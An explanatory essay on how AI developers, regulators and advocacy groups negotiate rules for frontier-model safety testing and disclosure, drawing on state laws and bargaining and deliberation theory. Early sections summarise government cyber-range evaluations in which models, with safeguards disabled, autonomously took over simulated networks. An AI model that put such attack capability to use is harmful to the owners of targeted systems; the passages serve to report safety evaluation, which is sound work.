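# How AI Developers, Regulators and Civil Society Reach Agreement on Safety Testing and Disclosure

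## What has to be agreed, by whom and where

Rules on AI safety testing and disclosure set out how the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, must check them for dangerous abilities and what they must tell others about the results. Three groups negotiate these rules: the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; the governments that regulate them; and civil society, meaning advocacy groups and independent researchers who speak for the public or some part of it. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, while the federal government has relied on voluntary promises. The European Union has its own law. Even where laws exist, legislators have mostly left the choice of tests a model must pass to developers or to later talks.

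### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to judge whether it could cause serious harm. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking ability with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. AISI's report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range, from first reconnaissance to full control, that would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, and it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

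AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, this time without planting a weak path for a model to find, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

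AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures measure what the models can do, which is more than the public could get from them. The network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. "Twelve out of twelve" means little to a reader who does not know these conditions, which is one reason the parties argue about how evaluators should test and report.

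### What developers disclose, to whom and when

A disclosure rule requires a developer to tell a regulator, an auditor or the public about its tests, risks or incidents. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing information by who should receive it. Only government would receive details of training runs and planned uses, which are commercially sensitive. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards. They admit that the two categories are hard to separate, because a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safety measure and a commercial asset.

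California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. By the time they release each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

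The state's Office of Emergency Services receives other information in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, companies send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

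New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, a difference that Pozza, Scott and White stress in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

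The public mostly sees all this through the "system card", the report a developer issues with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research. Both are third-party evaluators, organizations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices.

### Four levels of agreement

Two parties who both say they support safety testing may agree only that developers should test. They may still disagree on how to test, which results count as dangerous, and what must follow from a dangerous result.

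Few people openly oppose the principle. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals, from a company, advocacy groups, academics, a state legislature and Congress, and finds that most rely on skilled staff and orderly processes for managing risk. The proposals differ on which techniques reduce risk best.

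Government institutes have reached some agreement on method. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of these institutes, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members accept: evaluators should set their objective beforehand, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. The members had not settled how much to publish, since a full account of a dangerous test can help somebody reproduce the danger. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. Canada's institute argued at the time for publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material such as data on biological weapons.

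The choice of test method can considerably change how capable a model appears. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's hardest range in all 11 runs that finished. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that in one suite of Irregular's own hacking tests the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. These results are compatible because the tasks differ, but a rule triggered by solving the range would have applied to the model, while one triggered by solving "Elite" challenges would not.

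Agreement over Astra also went far but stopped short of the last level. OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold for hacking ability called "Critical". *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and that it paused work and slowed the model down. OpenAI released the model about a month later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). According to OpenAI, as relayed by SecurityWeek, a "Critical" rating required it to add safeguards before release. OpenAI then reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December AISI said its results supported the "Critical" rating.

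A developer and a government evaluator agreed that someone should test the model and on which side of the threshold it fell, but no shared rule specified what had to happen next. OpenAI decided that better safeguards were enough. A critic who thinks that such a model should stay off the market, or that a public authority should make the decision, cannot rely on SB 53, because the law requires each company to choose its own thresholds and remedies and then to follow them. Even those who signed the White House accord of September 2026 had not settled the question. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

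### What each group wants and fears

Developers worry about cost, secrecy and rivals. Running a test can be cheap, as the $168 break-in shows, but more of the expense comes from staff time, delayed releases and meeting different rules in different places. Developers want secrecy because a full description of how they trained a model would help their competitors. A company that tests thoroughly while others do not may also reach the market after them, which gives a cautious developer some reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Kolt and colleagues would use rivalry as an incentive by letting developers receive others' safety information only if they contribute their own.

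The industry does not have a single position. In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a patchwork of rules, while OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Regulators need enough expertise to understand what developers tell them. Kolt and colleagues add that regulators must be able to keep secrets, have the legal power to act, and be independent. Few agencies have all of this yet. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules. Funding does not make regulators faster, however. Two models solved AISI's hardest range the first time the institute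 tried them, though its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". An agency that writes a particular test into a regulation may find the test obsolete before the regulation takes effect.

Political backing is the other worry. Governments disagree with one another and sometimes change their own positions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. In between, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), from a panel he had asked for advice, recommended a "trust but verify" approach and acknowledged that experts disagree on how probable the gravest harms are. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to *Pritzker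 signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

Civil society groups want to prevent harm to the public, and they need access to do that. Three of them, including the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, published a plan called "Zero Trust" in 2023. As Narayanan and colleagues summarise it, developers would have to show that they comply with the rules before and after release, and independent auditors would get full access to models and data and publish their findings. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to financial accounting firms.

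These groups also differ among themselves. The "Zero Trust" plan deals mainly with consumer safety and market power, while the advocates behind SB 53 backed a narrower law about catastrophes that leaves developers a lot of discretion. Many of the groups are short of staff. Unlike a company with a policy department, a group with one or two technical specialists cannot follow a bill, a code of practice and a standards committee all at once.

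### The forums

The same question can come up in several places, and the place affects the answer because different parties have the power to draft and to block in each one.

| Forum | Who drafts | Who can block | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Legislators and staff, often from text that outside groups supply | A majority in either chamber; a governor or president by veto | A statute, usually with penalties |
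| Co-regulatory code | Experts whom a regulator appoints, after comments from companies and others | The regulator, by withholding approval; a company can refuse to sign | The duty in the law; the code is one way to meet it |
| Technical standards committee | Specialists, many of them on company payrolls | Any major interest that keeps up its objection | Nothing, until a law or contract refers to the standard |
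| Voluntary pledge | Companies and the government office that invites them | Each company for itself, by not signing | Reputation |
| Industry body | Member companies | Members, under the body's voting rules | The terms of membership |

Legislatures are more open to outsiders than the table may suggest. California legislative staff listed three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53. But one person can still stop a bill after both chambers have passed it, as happened with the 2024 veto.

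Under co-regulation, the law sets a duty and a negotiated code or technical standard sets out how to meet it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main example. Technical standards can acquire legal weight later, even though the committees that write them seem remote from politics. SB 53 already obliges large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so whoever shapes a testing standard also indirectly shapes what California expects those frameworks to cover. A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep, is the quickest to obtain because a company that dislikes the text can decline to join without stopping the others. Industry bodies, such as the standards body that developers are planning, can draw on expertise that governments lack, but outsiders have only as much say as the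 members give them.

In any of these forums, "consensus" on a text means that no party with the power to block it still objects, though some of those who let it pass may think it is wrong.

There are three main views of how such a text comes about. The first is that consensus is a bargain. Each party compares the terms on offer with what it would get if the talks failed, and developers make concessions when they expect legislators to impose something worse. The second view emphasizes deliberation, in which shared evidence and good arguments change what the parties believe and even what they want. The third is that a party may join the talks to postpone a decision, so a long and courteous negotiation can be a sign that someone is content with having no rule.

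## The view that consensus is a bargain struck under the threat of law

On the bargaining view, a developer agrees to a text on testing or disclosure when it prefers the terms to its fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. The fallback may be a stricter law, a different law in every state, or no rule at all. The regulator has a fallback too, and the two can agree only on terms that both prefer to their fallbacks. These terms are called the bargaining range.

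People who hold this view strongly add that the parties' fallbacks explain the content of an agreement better than the arguments made in the talks do. Suppose a developer hears the same case for independent audits two years in a row and agrees only in the second year, after an audit bill has passed one chamber. The arguments did not change, so the bill is the better explanation. On this view, evidence matters mostly through its effect on legislators. A test result that alarms them makes a law more likely, which can lead a developer to agree even if it has known the result for months.

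This view would also explain why nearly everyone supports safety testing but disagrees about what must happen after a dangerous result. A company gives up little by endorsing testing in principle, since it would run many of the tests anyway. Thresholds and remedies can delay a release, so a company has more reason to resist them unless it expects the law to impose something worse.

### Dividing the gain from a deal

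The economics behind the view goes back to John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, where neither can affect the other without the other's consent. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) restates the problem as the set of all payoff pairs that some agreement could produce, together with the pair that the two people get if they do not agree.

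Nash listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet, for example that the parties leave no joint gain unused and that two parties in identical positions get the same. He proved that only one rule meets them all, which is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If a deal creates 10 to share and one party gains x, the other gains 10 − x, and the product x(10 − x) is largest at x = 5. The parties therefore split the gain equally, but each adds its half to its own fallback, so the party with the better fallback ends up with more. Roth showed that the same rule follows if one replaces the condition about unused gains with the requirement that both parties do better than their fallbacks.

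Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the offers and counter-offers that Nash left out. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, and each prefers money now to money later. The first player values receiving 1 a round later at d1, and the second values it at d2, so a higher d means more patience. A player accepts any offer worth at least as much as waiting a round and making the next proposal. If the first player keeps x when proposing, and the second keeps y when proposing, then x = 1 − d2·y and y = 1 − d1·x. Solving these gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

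With d1 = 0.9 and d2 = 0.8, the first player gets 71% of the sum. If the two swap their levels of patience, the first player gets only 36%, despite still moving first. Two equally patient players at 0.9 split the sum 53 to 47.

It is hard to say in general which side is more patient in talks on AI safety. A developer that can keep selling its models during the talks loses little from another round, while an official whose term is about to end may lose a lot. But delay hurts a developer that needs legal certainty before a launch. Schmelzer (1997) found in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy* that, in environmental agreements, the state benefits when it discounts the future only slightly and when its bargaining costs are low.

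### Where the threat of law comes in

Nash and Rubinstein took the fallbacks as given. In talks about regulation, the fallbacks depend largely on the legislative threat, which is the chance that binding rules will follow if the talks fail. Segerson and Miceli built a model around that chance in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997; journal version 1998). Most of the relevant theory is about pollution, because governments began making voluntary agreements with polluters long before they made any with AI companies.

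In the model, a regulator and a polluting firm first try to agree on how much pollution the firm will cut. If they agree, no law follows. If they fail, a legislature imposes a mandatory cut with probability p, and otherwise the firm carries on as before. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with p times the cost of the law, and the regulator compares benefits in the same way. Compared with a law, an agreement lets the firm choose the cheapest way to make the cut and saves the regulator administrative costs.

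Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally produces a larger cut in pollution. If the probability is high enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, give a further reason why the two sides can always find acceptable terms. Without a deal, there will be either a strict law or no law, and neither side knows which. If each extra unit of pollution control costs the firm more than the last, the firm prefers a certain, moderate cut in pollution to an even chance of a severe cut or none. The regulator prefers the moderate cut too, because it values each extra unit less than the last. A deal also spares the regulator the effort of getting a law passed.

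### A worked example

Suppose legislators are considering a testing law with a stringency of 80. In a negotiated deal, each unit of stringency lowers the developer's payoff by 1 and raises the regulator's by 1. The law would lower the developer's payoff by 90, because its rigid rules add 10 to the 80. It would raise the regulator's payoff by 70, because the effort of passing it subtracts 10. If the talks fail, the law passes with probability p. A deal ends the attempt to pass the law.

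A developer that refuses a deal expects to lose 90p, so it accepts any stringency up to 90p. A regulator that refuses expects to gain 70p, so it accepts any stringency of at least 70p. The total gain from a deal is the difference, 20p, and splitting it equally sets the stringency at 80p.

| Chance of the law (p) | Least the regulator accepts | Most the developer accepts | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
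| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 81 | 72 |

The case for testing is equally strong in every row, yet the agreed text is five times as strict at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.1. Patience makes much less difference. At p = 0.5 the two sides have 10 points to divide. If the developer moves first and is the more patient side (0.9 against 0.8 in Rubinstein's formula above), it can keep the text's strictness to about 38. A regulator with the same advantages gets about 42. A clever negotiator can therefore gain a few points within the range, but the threat determines where the range lies.

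The result depends partly on the assumption that the regulator bears the cost of 10 only if the law passes. If it had to bear that cost in any case, it would expect 80p − 10 from pursuing the bill, which is negative whenever p is below 0.125. A developer that knew this would offer nothing at p = 0.1, because it could count on the regulator to drop the bill.

The other assumption is that a deal ends the attempt to legislate. An official in Washington may be unable to promise that, since states can pass their own laws. If a deal only reduces the chance of a law from 0.5 to 0.3, and the law would replace the deal if it passed, the most the developer would accept falls from 45 to about 26, and an equal split falls from 40 to about 23.

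### Raising and lowering the threat

In the example, each 0.1 that advocates add to p makes the agreed text stricter by 8. They can raise p without a seat at the talks, by finding a sponsor for a bill, publicising an incident or winning over a committee chair. Even a bill that never passes can have this effect. If it raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 and the parties then settle, the text moves from 8 to 40, but the public record will show only a voluntary agreement and a failed bill.

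Lobbying works in the other direction. A developer that brings p down from 0.5 to 0.4 saves 8 on the deal, so it has reason to spend up to 8 on lobbying. It can lobby while negotiating sincerely, and if the view is right, we should expect companies to do both. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability of a law as the outcome of a contest between environmental and industry lobbies.

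*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a polluter that makes campaign contributions to persuade legislators to weaken a law. If the talks fail, the polluter has to pay for both the contributions and compliance with the weakened law. It would therefore accept an agreement somewhat stricter than that law to avoid the cost of lobbying, provided that somebody can enforce the agreement.

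A regulator can also raise p, for instance by collecting evidence that the harm is real and that industry can afford the remedy. Fleckinger and Glachant studied how a firm might discourage this work by cleaning up a little on its own before talks begin. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one, so p falls and the firm later negotiates easier terms. In this model, self-regulation makes society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows it, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. If the regulator's effort instead makes the law stricter without changing its chance of passing, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare.

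AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, which would fit the first step of this account. They may have had other reasons, such as reassuring business customers, and we cannot tell from the frameworks alone which reason mattered most.

### Acting before anyone negotiates

If firms act early enough, there may be no talks. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, they and the firms compete for influence over the rules. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. A firm can prevent a law by cutting just enough pollution that consumers no longer think a campaign is worth its cost.

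How much firms must cut voluntarily to prevent a campaign depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. When organising is very hard, firms need do nothing, because no campaign will come. As it gets easier, firms have to cut more, and in some cases it becomes so easy that they give up on voluntary cuts and fight over the law. This reversal doesn't happen in the worked example because the regulator there promises to stop in return for a deal, whereas consumers in this model promise nothing and can campaign even after accepting the voluntary cut.

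The evidence comes from American factories. Starting in 1987, a federal law made manufacturers report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the first figures became public in 1989. Maxwell and colleagues followed 17 chemicals whose releases, they write, no regulation limited at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership per head in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members per head had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped, after allowing for income, population and other differences.

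Pollution might itself affect how many people join such groups, so the economists first predicted membership from traits such as education and voting, then compared those predictions with releases. This helps, but it does not fully isolate the threat of law, since a factory in a well-educated state may also clean up because its employees or customers expect it to.

A federal programme offers a second comparison. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of the same 17 chemicals to half the 1988 level by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing. Between 1991 and 1994 releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, against 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled coming regulation, though they admit that its effect is hard to measure. The programme also offered companies good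 publicity and some technical help.

Disclosure may also have contributed to the cuts in emissions. Companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock value on the day the first figures came out, and those whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their industry peers. That could reflect fear of regulation or simply pressure from investors. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a research summary, reports that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. The pollution record is consistent with the view that threats work, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

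### Several developers, and promises that nobody can enforce

The models so far mostly treat industry as a single negotiator. When several firms face the same threat, each wants the others to make the concessions that would prevent a law. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax. They found that some firms still have reason to take part, even though the rest benefit without contributing.

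A firm in such a group contributes because the deal would fail without it. This may be easier to arrange among a few frontier developers than among hundreds of factories, since everybody can see who has stayed out, but it also gives each large developer some leverage if it refuses to sign. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on voluntary limits, because firms can prevent a law in more situations when they act together. They showed that consumers gain from this too, but only if one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works.

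Enforcement is a harder problem for voluntary commitments. If a company breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature. According to Glachant's 2004 paper, the company complies if keeping the promise costs less than the law would cost it later, discounted for the delay.

In the worked example with p = 0.5, the parties agree on 40, and the expected cost of the law is 45. If the developer values a cost one period away at 90% of the same cost today, breaking its promise costs the equivalent of 40.5, so it keeps the promise at 40. At 80%, breaking the promise costs the equivalent of only 36, so it breaks it. It would still sign, because refusing brings the expected cost of 45 immediately, while breaking the promise postpones it. The strictest promise this developer would keep is 36, just above the regulator's minimum of 35. Below about 78%, the developer would not keep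 any promise that the regulator would want.

These figures are based on p staying at 0.5 after the breach. A conspicuous broken promise might anger legislators and raise p, which would make companies more careful. But the regulator also has to guess how patient the company is. In Glachant's model, the regulator can ask for a modest cut that even an impatient company would deliver, or ask for more and risk getting nothing until a law passes. Signing without meaning to comply is the simplest form of strategic delay.

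Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, nonetheless found that agreements of this kind can work better than legislation when lobbying strongly affects the legislature, so that any law would be weak, and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The results were partly different in the earlier version, where agreements were preferable if the polluter was patient and the legislature resisted lobbying, or if the polluter was impatient and the legislature was easily swayed. Since the ranking changed between two versions of a similar model, it would be unwise to treat either result as a rule for AI policy. In both versions, though, a promise is worth less when the company cares little about a law that may come years later.

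### When a weak rule is worse than none

A weak threat tends to produce a weak rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can do harm, though many negotiators would assume it is harmless and accept it as a first step.

Their model has a regulator and two companies. One company makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical screening tool. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one company or both. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the model maker brings the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist either raises or leaves unchanged. Each company pays for its own improvement, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement. Safer products earn more. If either company walks away, both get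 nothing.

In the simplest case, all the cost and revenue parameters are 1, and the model maker and the specialist share the revenue equally. Without regulation, the model maker brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the model maker can stop investing in safety altogether. The specialist will do all the work, because its revenue of 0.245 slightly exceeds its costs of about 0.240, which makes staying slightly better than walking away. The model maker's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls almost to zero. The finished product has a safety level of 0.49, lower than it had with no rule.

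With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one slightly above 0.5 improves safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that when safety is the only attribute in the model, there is always some minimum that makes the product less safe, however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

The result depends on the rule covering only the specialist. If the regulator also requires the model maker to reach 0.5 and sets the specialist's minimum at 1, safety doubles to 1 and both companies earn 0.25, more than they did without regulation. They could not have reached this outcome by themselves, because the specialist moves last and would profit from doing less than it promised, and the model maker knows this. A law makes the promise believable, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation even when nobody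 is threatening to impose it. The bargaining view has to account for such cases, in which industry prefers some rule to none.

The model also assumes that the regulator always enforces the minimum. If the specialist could ignore it, the model maker could not cut its own safety work and count on the specialist to make up for it. The model further assumes that the companies care about safety only because customers pay for it, so harm to anyone else does not enter their decisions. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main duties on developers of frontier models, so the backfiring result does not apply to them directly. It would be a reason for caution if a compromise moved those duties to the businesses that build products on top of the models.

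### Objections

All these models assume that the parties' preferences are fixed, but people in long negotiations often change their minds. The models can easily accommodate some of these changes. For example, a developer that feared an outside audit would take six months, then learns it takes two weeks, will accept more auditing at the same p without changing its underlying aims. But even in a laboratory, patience and fallbacks don't fully determine how people bargain. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning and fairness affected the outcome as well as rationality, and that players tended to refuse offers they thought unfair.

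A defender of this view can reply that a dislike of unfair offers is one more preference, and add it to the payoffs. But a theory that counts every change of mind as a new payoff can explain any agreed text. The view is worth holding only if some evidence could count against it, such as developers regularly making major concessions when a law was very unlikely, or texts changing a great deal after new evidence while the chance of a law stayed the same.

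Another problem is that nobody knows p. In the worked example, a deal is possible only if the regulator's estimate of p is no more than about 1.3 times the developer's. If the regulator puts the law's chance at 50% and the developer puts it at 30%, the regulator wants at least 35 and the developer will offer at most 27. Talks then fail, although any shared estimate would have made a deal possible. Each side also has an incentive to misstate its estimate.

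Supporters of the view answer that committee votes and governors' public statements bring the estimates closer together, and that a gap between the estimates explains why some talks collapse. I find this reasonable, but the uncertainty can last until the end, as it did with the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The view is therefore more useful for predicting which way a text will move when a threat grows or fades than for predicting its exact final terms.

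The last objection concerns people who take no part in the bargaining. They may suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model, and the bargain protects them only as far as the regulator does. At p = 0.5, the expected stringency of the law in the example is 40. The regulator would still settle for 36, because a deal saves it the effort of passing the law, and the public would then get less protection than it could have expected if the regulator had refused. Hansen (1997) found that voluntary agreements that reduce social welfare cannot be ruled out. Giving the legislature an effective veto over such agreements reduces the risk but does not remove it.

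One can reply that the view explains how agreements come about without claiming that they are fair. It also suggests a remedy, since outsiders can improve the terms without being present by raising p. Maxwell and colleagues' finding that consumers gain from self-regulation depends on consumers always being able to organise and fight. In their model, consumers hold back only when the voluntary cut is good enough. People in other countries, who have no vote in the legislature that makes the threat, cannot organise and fight in this way.

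## The view that consensus comes from reasons and shared evidence

People who cannot threaten a developer may still be able to persuade it. On the deliberative view, parties agree on testing and disclosure because they give each other reasons and evidence, and some of them change their minds. A developer might enter the talks convinced that outside audits add nothing, then support them after an evaluator finds a flaw that the developer's staff had missed. This could happen even if the developer's options without an agreement stayed the same.

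People who hold this view accept that parties also bargain, but they think that reasons can produce some of the agreement. They also think that people who lose an argument have more cause to accept the result than people who lose to a more powerful party. Much depends on how the organisers run the talks, so these theorists discuss procedure at length.

### What the process requires

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) set the highest standard, which is that only the "unforced force of the better argument" should settle a discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of the rules he proposed. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express wishes and needs, and nobody may use coercion to prevent this. Speakers must assert only what they believe and, when asked, justify it or explain why they will not.

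Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in such a discussion. A rule on reporting AI incidents would therefore have to be acceptable to a patient whose hospital could be shut down by a misused model, as well as to the developer and the regulator. He also tried to derive a stricter moral principle from the rules of argument, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any of his followers or critics think the derivation works. One can still judge actual talks by how far they fall short of those rules.

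The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask for less, setting four requirements in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*. People who want to impose a rule must give reasons for it, which should be ones that others seeking fair terms could not reasonably reject. The people they address must be able to understand those reasons. The discussion must lead to a decision that binds everyone for some time, but the decision must remain open to later challenge.

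A developer that withholds a test result because publication would hurt its share price gives the public no reason to accept the secrecy. The public could accept secrecy on the grounds that publication would help criminals repeat an attack, provided this is true. Gutmann and Thompson allow bargaining, voting and even secret operations, as long as somebody justifies these methods in open discussion at some point. They do not expect deliberation to produce agreement in most cases. When it fails, they want each side to justify its position in the way that least widens their disagreement, so that the two can still cooperate on related questions.

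The political scientist James Fishkin turned deliberation into a research method. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes how organisers poll a random, representative sample of the public, then invite them to discuss the issues over a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts and politicians who disagree. Organisers then poll them again to measure how far their opinions have changed.

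The lab has already used the method on AI. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in October 2025, it brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which concerns algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI. It compared the participants with control groups. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes an exercise a month later, which Meta organised with the lab and firms including Microsoft and Cohere, where 503 people in India and the United States discussed how companies should use AI agents. Such exercises show what ordinary people think once they know more, but they cannot alone produce an agreement between developers and regulators, who may ignore the result.

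### Negotiating a regulation

Philip Harter, an American expert on administrative law, wanted the parties affected by a regulation to write it themselves. Under the usual American procedure, an agency proposes a regulation, collects comments and often has to defend the final version in court. In *Negotiating Regulations*, Harter (1982) argued that this procedure encourages each side to exaggerate, because it is addressing a judge or an official rather than its opponents. The agency then has to guess which points matter most to each side.

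He gave the example of a standard that can be strict or lenient and can take effect soon or late. One side wants a strict standard soon, and the other wants a lenient one later. An agency that tries to give each side something may choose a lenient standard that takes effect soon, although both might have preferred a strict one with more time to prepare. The two sides could discover this by talking directly. In talks on AI, a developer might accept a demanding outside test if it had a year to prepare, and a civil society group might gladly agree to the delay.

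Talking can also show the parties that they disagree less than they thought. Environmentalists near Seattle opposed a dam because they feared that builders would develop the valley below it, while farmers in the valley wanted the dam built to stop floods. When the two groups negotiated, they found that both wanted to preserve the valley.

Harter warned against what he called the "hot tub" view, that people become open and reasonable as soon as somebody labels a process non-adversarial. He thought negotiation would probably work only under certain conditions:

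- No party can get its way alone, and a decision is coming whether or not the parties agree.
- About 15 people at most sit at the table.
- The issues are ripe for decision, and there are several of them to trade.
- Nobody has to compromise on fundamental values.
- The outcome does not hang on research whose results nobody can predict.
- The parties expect the agency to use what they agree.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted much of this in *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1982). It added that a neutral "convenor" and the agency should decide together who takes part, that no interest should hold more than a third of the seats, and that the agency should consider paying participants' expenses. The agency would still make the final decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*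 notes that people have since questioned whether the method saves time or prevents lawsuits.

Harter's first condition is about power, and a bargaining theorist would agree with it. His proposal therefore belongs only partly to the deliberative view, because he expected reasons to matter once no party could win outright. AI testing meets some of his conditions better than others. The parties have plenty to trade, including the choice of tests, the timing and who sees the results. But testing methods are changing quickly, and some critics object on principle to anyone building the most capable models.

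The condition about research is especially awkward because the result of a safety test may determine whether a developer can release a model at all. Parties may refuse to commit before they know the result. Harter found an exception in a dispute over whether dredging would damage nearby wetlands. The two sides agreed in advance to accept a study's findings, because each knew it could not sustain its position if the findings went against it. A developer and a regulator could do the same by agreeing on a test and a threshold before anyone runs the test.

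### When a claim that nobody can check is believable

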